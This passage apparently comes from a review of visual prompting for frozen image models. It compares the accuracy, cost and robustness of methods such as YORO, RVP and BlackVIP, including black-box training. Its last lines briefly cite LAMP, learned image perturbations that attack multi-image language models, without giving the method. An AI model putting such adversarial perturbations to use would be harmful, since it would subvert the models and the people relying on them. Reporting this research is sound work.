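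Here $k$ is the number of outputs and $\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$ is the sum of their variances. The value of $\rho$ is chosen from six options using validation images kept separate from the training and test images. The adjustment raised average accuracy across four versions of CLIP from 72.7% to 77.2%.

On CLIP ViT-B/32, with 16 training images per class, YORO averaged 76.2% over eleven datasets, compared with 71.0% for DVP and 68.3% for the 2022 method. DVP is the fairer comparison because it uses the same descriptions as YORO, while the 2022 method has one sentence per class. YORO is also much faster. On Flowers102, it took 17 seconds and reached 94.0%, while DVP took about an hour and reached 80.9%.

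On ResNet-18, YORO's large lead over a visual prompt and linear layer trained together is partly due to a difference in image size. YORO resized the images to 192 × 192 pixels, while the older experiments pasted them into the frame at their original size, which is 32 × 32 for SVHN and CIFAR. When Li and colleagues ran YORO with images at their original size, its average fell from 68.6% to 54.7%, slightly below that of the jointly trained prompt and layer. In another comparison, both methods used full-size images with the pattern laid over them, and YORO led by 69.1% to 60.8%.

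These results also have a simpler explanation. A ResNet's 1,000 outputs are a linear function of the features in its second-to-last layer, so a linear rule applied to the outputs is also a linear classifier on those features. YORO is therefore close to a linear probe, but it needs only the model's outputs. Its accuracy is also close to that of the linear probes Chen and colleagues trained on ResNet-18, which average 67.9% on the same twelve datasets. YORO's advantage over trained visual prompts is largely the one linear probes already had.

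### What trained pixels still add

Another paper from September 2026 with the same first author keeps the trained prompt. In it, Li and colleagues present RVP, which learns how much weight to give each of a class's 20 descriptions and then corrects the class scores using the scores of the other classes. If $f$ is the row of initial class scores, the final scores are

$$f(I + E)$$

where $E$ is a trained matrix that starts at zero. For example, if two aircraft models share most of their descriptions, $E$ can subtract some of one model's score from the other's.

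| Method | Visual prompt | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 method | One, trained | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| AttrVR | One, trained | 69.8% | 78.5% |
| DVP | Several, trained | 71.0% | 79.7% |
| RVP | One, trained | 75.8% | 82.7% |
| YORO | Untrained | 76.2% | 81.2% |

RVP is the most accurate method on ViT-B/16, but YORO does better on ViT-B/32 and on both ResNet versions of CLIP that the two papers tested. Averaged over all four models, YORO's accuracy is 77.2% and RVP's is 76.0%.

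The RVP paper also derives the linear relationship, mentioned earlier, between an image's vector and its class scores. Take a fixed visual prompt and let $\hat v$ be the prompted image's vector, scaled to length one. If the rows of $T$ are the text vectors of all the descriptions, also scaled to length one, the similarities are $\tau T\hat v$. A method that combines them with fixed weights $\omega$ gives the class scores

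$$\omega^\top(\tau T \hat v) = W\hat v, \qquad W = \tau\,\omega^\top T$$

This has the same form as a linear probe on CLIP's image features. After training, one could discard the text encoder and all the descriptions and keep only $W$. RVP has this form, and so does YORO, with a constant added to each class's score. AttrVR does not, because its choice of descriptions depends on the image.

The descriptions can still help find a good $W$ from few examples. When Li and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier together with a visual prompt on ViT-B/16, the combination averaged only 76.3%, well below both RVP and YORO. But only the visual prompt can change $\hat v$, so the case for training pixels depends on how much that change helps once the output side is good.

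In two ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method), removing the trained visual prompt lowers AttrVR's average accuracy from 77.7% to 67.0% and RVP's from 82.7% to 78.0%. Much of this comes from EuroSAT, where accuracy drops by 45 and 34 points respectively. On the ten other datasets that both papers used, the trained prompt adds 8.2 points to AttrVR but only 1.7 to RVP. RVP does very slightly better without it on flowers and on the scenes in SUN397. Only RVP has trained weights on the output side, so it seems that a better output rule can provide much of the accuracy that the trained prompt added to AttrVR.

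Even these figures may overstate how much the trained pixels help. Both ablations shrink the image and surround it with an empty border, which probably lowers accuracy by itself. AttrVR's descriptions scored 68.2% on full-size images and 67.0% on bordered ones. The drop on EuroSAT is also partly due to RVP's output rule. RVP reached only 58.5% there without a trained prompt, while YORO reached 82.3% with an untrained prompt and the usually weaker ViT-B/32. Trained pixels still help on EuroSAT, since the 2022 method reached 85.9% and DVP 88.5% with ViT-B/32.

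Li and colleagues also tested whether training helps by starting from YORO's solution and training the prompt for 20 more passes through the data. In each run, they used validation images to choose between the untrained prompt and the trained versions. They chose the untrained prompt in 72.7% of runs on ViT-B/32, but chose a trained prompt more often on ViT-B/16. Averaged over the four versions of CLIP, the additional training lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 77.0%. This is good evidence against training by default but weaker evidence that training cannot help, because the validation sets had at most four images per class, ties went to the untrained prompt, and 20 passes is short compared with the 1,000 in the 2022 experiments.

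SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is the clearest exception. In three set-ups with ordinary classifiers, the additional training raised accuracy on it by 4.7, 12.1 and 24.1 points. In the set-up with the largest gain, Li and colleagues also trained the pixels while keeping the label mapping fixed. Accuracy still rose by 22.8 points, from 60.6% to 83.4%, and that gain can only have come from the changed input. Traffic signs showed a smaller gain of the same kind.

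In the 2022 experiments with CLIP, the text prompts were fixed, so the whole 24-point gain came from changing the pixels. But for most of the datasets in these later comparisons, a well-fitted output rule achieves as much or more with little or no help from trained pixels. Training the prompt is most useful when the frozen model's outputs do not separate the new classes well, as with house numbers. The 16-shot comparisons on CLIP barely test such cases, because their eleven datasets include neither SVHN nor CLEVR, the two on which the 2022 prompts beat linear probes by a wide margin.

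## What is gained by leaving the weights alone

Besides accuracy, Bahng and colleagues gave two reasons for changing a model's inputs. They argued that it gives users control, and that a frozen model keeps its general knowledge and so performs better on data unlike its training images.

### Control for the user

Since a visual prompt is part of the image, users can apply one to a model whose weights they cannot access. Bahng and colleagues mention a pedestrian who wears a prompt, and online services, which people can influence only through their inputs.

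These cases differ in how much of the image the user controls. Someone who uploads a file can set every pixel, while a pedestrian controls only a small patch of the scene, which car cameras capture from changing distances and angles. The 2022 experiments provide little evidence about the pedestrian's case, because the frame always covered the same pixels, and patches at random locations did worse than fixed ones.

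An earlier paper offers better evidence. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, took the method for attacking image models and reversed its goal. An attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the model's error $L$ as large as possible, while they looked for one that makes it as small as possible:

$$\delta_{\text{unadv}} = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta;\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

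Here $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes. They trained a separate patch for each class and placed it on the training images at random positions and angles, so that it would also work on real objects. Then they printed patches, taped them to four household objects and photographed the objects with a phone.

An ordinary ImageNet classifier recognised a toy racing car in 22% of photographs without a patch and in 83% with one. Accuracy rose from 22% to 44% for an eggnog container, from 39% to 56% for a coffee pot and from 67% to 83% for a model plane. These percentages are all multiples of one eighteenth, so there were probably only about 18 photographs per condition, and the coffee pot's gain would then come from three photographs.

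The patches also helped under conditions absent from their training. A patch covering 5% of an ImageNet photograph raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 points across 15 kinds of image corruption. In simulated bad weather, a drone landed more reliably on a pad with a trained pattern.

This makes the pedestrian example more plausible, although a patch has an easier job than a visual prompt. Each patch promotes one class, and whoever attaches it already knows what the object is. That is enough for a pedestrian who only wants the car to detect a person. A visual prompt is the same on every image and still has to help the model tell the classes apart. Salman and colleagues also assumed a designer with access to both the object and the model, such as a drone operator who can repaint the landing pad, but a pedestrian does not have access to the models in passing cars.

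### Finding a prompt without gradients

The 2022 method still needs gradients to find a prompt, and therefore needs access to the model's weights. Bahng and colleagues claimed independence from the model only "at test time". If a company keeps its weights secret, only the company can make prompts this way.

Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, had already found a way to train a prompt with black-box access. Their method, BAR, makes small random changes to the prompt, measures how each affects the model's error and averages the results into a rough estimate of the gradient. They used it to adapt ImageNet classifiers to three medical tasks: detecting autism from brain scans, diabetic eye disease from retina images and types of skin lesion. In every comparison, BAR came within three points of the same approach with true gradients.

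Tsai and colleagues also adapted commercial services, including a model from the image-recognition company Clarifai that flags gore, drugs and nudity. They used about 24,000 queries, costing $23.04, to turn it into an autism detector with 67.3% accuracy on a dataset where about half the people had autism. This is good evidence that outsiders can repurpose a closed model, but it is less clear that doing so is worthwhile. For eye disease, the Clarifai model reached 72.8% accuracy at a cost of $31.68, while a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on twice as many images reached 73.4%.

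Oh, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *BlackVIP*, applied the idea to CLIP with a different estimate, which takes two queries per image. It shifts all the adjustable values $\phi$ at once by a small random amount $c\Delta$, then by the opposite amount, and compares the errors:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(\phi + c\Delta) - L(\phi - c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta^{-1}$$

The last factor divides the fraction by each value's own entry in $\Delta$. If $c$ is 0.01 and the errors are 1.30 and 1.34, the fraction is −2. A value with the entry 1 then gets a gradient of −2, so training increases it, while a value with the entry −1 gets a gradient of 2, so training decreases it. Every value's estimate comes from the same single difference, so the estimates are very noisy and only become useful over many steps. The problem gets worse as the number of values grows, and a 30-pixel frame has almost 70,000.

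BlackVIP therefore trains a small network instead of the prompt's pixels. A frozen image model, separate from CLIP, summarises each image as a vector, and a decoder turns this vector into a pattern that covers the whole image, so each image gets its own prompt. The trainable part has about 9,000 values.

Oh and colleagues compared the methods on 14 datasets, using CLIP's ViT-B/16 version and 16 training images per class:

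| Method | True gradients? | Average accuracy | Datasets where it beat text prompts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts only | – | 57.6% | – |
| Frame | No | 58.8% | 4 |
| BAR | No | 61.4% | 6 |
| BlackVIP | No | 64.0% | 13 |
| Frame | Yes | 71.1% | 13 |

When trained without gradients, the 2022 frame barely improves on text prompts. BlackVIP gains just under half as much as the frame does when trained with gradients. About 84% of BlackVIP's gain comes from SVHN, EuroSAT and CLEVR, and it gains an average of only 1.3 points on the other eleven datasets.

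The shortfall comes mainly from noisy gradient estimates rather than from BlackVIP's design. Oh, Seo and colleagues (2024) also trained BlackVIP's network with true gradients in *Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting*, an extended version of the paper. The network's average accuracy on SVHN, CLEVR and OxfordPets was 64.6% with true gradients and 56.9% with estimated ones.

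Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) did much better with black-box access in *Training Spatial-Frequency Visual Prompts and Probabilistic Clusters for Accurate Black-Box Transfer Learning*. Their method reached 72.5% on the same 14 datasets, slightly more than the frame reached with gradients. It uses one prompt for all images, which combines a frame with a change to the image's low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and shading. It also compares the model's full list of class probabilities with a typical list for each class, instead of taking the top answer. On the texture dataset DTD, text prompts alone reached 44.7%, the new prompt 48.5% and the full method 59.7%, so most of the gain came from comparing the probabilities.

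Users with black-box access may not need a trained prompt at all. YORO, which also needs only a model's outputs, reached 82.3% on EuroSAT with ViT-B/32. BlackVIP reached 73.1% and Cho and colleagues' method reached 80.3% with ViT-B/16, which is usually stronger. However, YORO used more detailed text descriptions.

### What control costs

A visual prompt has few trainable values, but training it with gradients takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store intermediate results from the whole model. Oh and colleagues measured peak memory on ImageNet with a ViT-B model:

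| Method | Trainable values | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 86 million | 21.7 GB |
| Frame, with gradients | 69,000 | 11.9 GB |
| BlackVIP | 9,000 | 2.4 GB |
| Linear probe | 513,000 | 1.6 GB |

The frame has over 1,000 times fewer trainable values than fine-tuning, but it needs more than half as much memory as fine-tuning and about seven times as much as a linear probe.

Training without gradients saves memory but takes many more queries. Oh and colleagues estimate that 10,000 queries, or $12 at Clarifai's prices, can roughly double CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, though only where that accuracy starts low. According to the extended version, they averaged five estimates per step and ran most datasets for 5,000 passes through the training images. Full training on EuroSAT's 160 images therefore takes about 8 million image queries, which would cost $9,600 at the same prices. They did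 not have to pay this because CLIP's weights are public. They report that training with true gradients reaches the same accuracy in a fiftieth of the iterations.

A user may also lose control when the operator changes the model. Oh and colleagues trained prompts on the original CLIP and tested them on compressed copies, which store each weight with fewer bits. With 16 bits, BlackVIP raised accuracy on SVHN from 18.0% to 43.8%, but with 8 bits it raised accuracy only from 15.0% to 16.3%. On CLEVR, the gain shrank from 20 points to 2. Operators compress models to save money, and a customer might learn of the change only when a carefully trained prompt stopped working.

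### Does freezing the weights make a model more robust?

The second argument is about distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on. Fine-tuning can overwrite a model's general knowledge with patterns that happen to hold in the new training images. Bahng and colleagues reasoned that prompting avoids this because the weights stay fixed.

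They tested it on three datasets from WILDS, a benchmark for distribution shift. Camelyon17 asks whether tissue contains a tumour, with test images from other hospitals. FMoW asks what satellite images show, with other regions and years in the test set. iWildCam asks which animal appears in photographs from automatic cameras, and the test photographs come from other cameras. These are the results for CLIP:

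| Method | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt only | 14.1% | 13.5% | 52.7% | 26.8% |
| With visual prompt | 51.7% | 32.9% | 89.8% | 58.1% |
| Linear probe | 66.7% | 36.3% | 84.9% | 62.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 54.9% | 46.6% | 83.3% | 61.6% |

The visual prompt outperforms the linear probe and fine-tuning only on Camelyon17. On the other two datasets, it trails both by 8 to 9 points on average. The advantage on Camelyon17 also does not hold for every model. With the ResNet-50, the prompt reached 84.5%, compared with 90.2% for the linear probe and 88.0% for fine-tuning.

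Bahng and colleagues emphasised that the average gaps were smaller than on the twelve ordinary datasets. The gap to fine-tuning shrank from 8.7 points to 3.5, but the gap to the linear probe barely changed, from 4.9 to 4.5. This is roughly what we would expect if frozen weights are what matters. A linear probe also leaves the model's weights alone, so prompts should have an advantage over fine-tuning but not over linear probes.

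Even the smaller gap between prompting and fine-tuning on the WILDS datasets is weak evidence that prompting is more robust to distribution shift, because those datasets differ from the other twelve in other ways too. A better test would compare each method's accuracy on new images from the training hospitals with its accuracy on images from other hospitals. Bahng and colleagues reported only the accuracy on images from other hospitals.

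The extended BlackVIP paper also reports results on WILDS, using 16 training images per class and no gradients. BlackVIP raised average accuracy from 28.0% to 37.1%, with most of the gain coming from Camelyon17. Oh and colleagues did not compare it with linear probes or fine-tuning, so the results show that prompts can help under distribution shift, but not that they help more than those methods.

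Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds that Bahng introduced with other colleagues in 2020, tests the premise more directly. Each digit usually appears on its own colour in training, so a model can do well by relying on the background, but that pairing is rare in the test images. Oh and colleagues used 16 training images per digit and made the colour match the digit in 80% or 90% of them. Cho and colleagues later repeated the test with their own method.

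| Method | 80% matching | 90% matching |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt only | 37.6% | 37.3% |
| Frame, with gradients | 57.9% | 43.6% |
| Frame, without gradients | 60.3% | 53.9% |
| BlackVIP | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| Cho and colleagues | 73.2% | 75.2% |

The frame trained with gradients lost 14 points when the misleading cue got stronger. It still beat text prompts alone, but freezing the weights did not stop it from picking up an accidental pattern. CLIP presumably responds to colour already, and a prompt can make it rely on colour more. More data did not solve the problem. With 32 images per digit, the frame improved to 69.7% with the weaker cue but stayed at 42.9% with the stronger one.

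The same frame does better on Biased MNIST without gradients, even though true gradients are normally a large advantage. In another test by Oh and colleagues, the model had to read a digit near the edge of the image and ignore one in the centre. The training images contained no misleading colours, and the frame reached 86.8% with gradients but only 16.2% without them. Gradients probably hurt on Biased MNIST because they fit the frame more closely to the colour cue.

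Oh and colleagues credited BlackVIP's better result to its use of a separate prompt for each image. But Cho and colleagues did even better with one shared prompt, and concluded that robustness does not always require prompts that depend on the image. BlackVIP-SE, a lighter variant in the extended paper, also makes a prompt for each image but scored only 55.7% at the weaker setting, lower than both frames. None of these papers tested linear probes or fine-tuning on Biased MNIST, so fine-tuning might have done even worse than the frame.

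### A theoretical case for robustness

The extended paper also argues for robustness mathematically. Late in training, the prompt keeps moving slightly around its best value, and Oh and colleagues show that under certain assumptions these movements approximately follow a normal distribution. This lets them borrow a result about randomised smoothing, a technique that adds random noise to an image many times and takes the model's most common answer. They conclude that the answer cannot change if someone alters the image by less than a distance

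$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's probability, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. $\lambda_{\min}$ is the prompt's smallest variance in any direction.

That last term is a serious problem because a frame never changes the centre of the image and so has zero variance there. This makes $R$ zero for any alteration that can fall anywhere in the image, so the theorem gives no guarantee for such alterations. BlackVIP's prompts cover the whole image, but about 9,000 trainable values cannot make 150,528 pixel values vary independently, so under the paper's approximation $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero for BlackVIP too.

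The guarantee also applies to a vote over many prompts, but both methods use only one in practice, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. Even a positive $R$ would cover only small changes to pixel values, and a different hospital's scanner or a new background colour can change an image much more.

### Steering "in any direction"

Bahng and colleagues ended by claiming that changing inputs can steer a trained model in "any" direction. They suggested, for example, that a prompt for a model that turns one image into another could change the style of its output. They also contrasted prompting with domain adaptation, which makes new images look more like familiar ones. A prompt can also give a classifier a different task with different labels.

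All their own experiments were on classification, and one counts against the claim. When they swapped the outputs for cats and dogs, the prompted classifier did far worse than with the natural assignment. Some behaviors are evidently much harder to produce by prompting than others, and a prompt works best when the target behavior is close to what the model already does.

They suggested that future prompts could lower a model's accuracy as well as raise it. Attackers can also exploit this openness to inputs. *LAMP* (2026), for instance, presents learned image perturbations that attack language models that can process several images at once.
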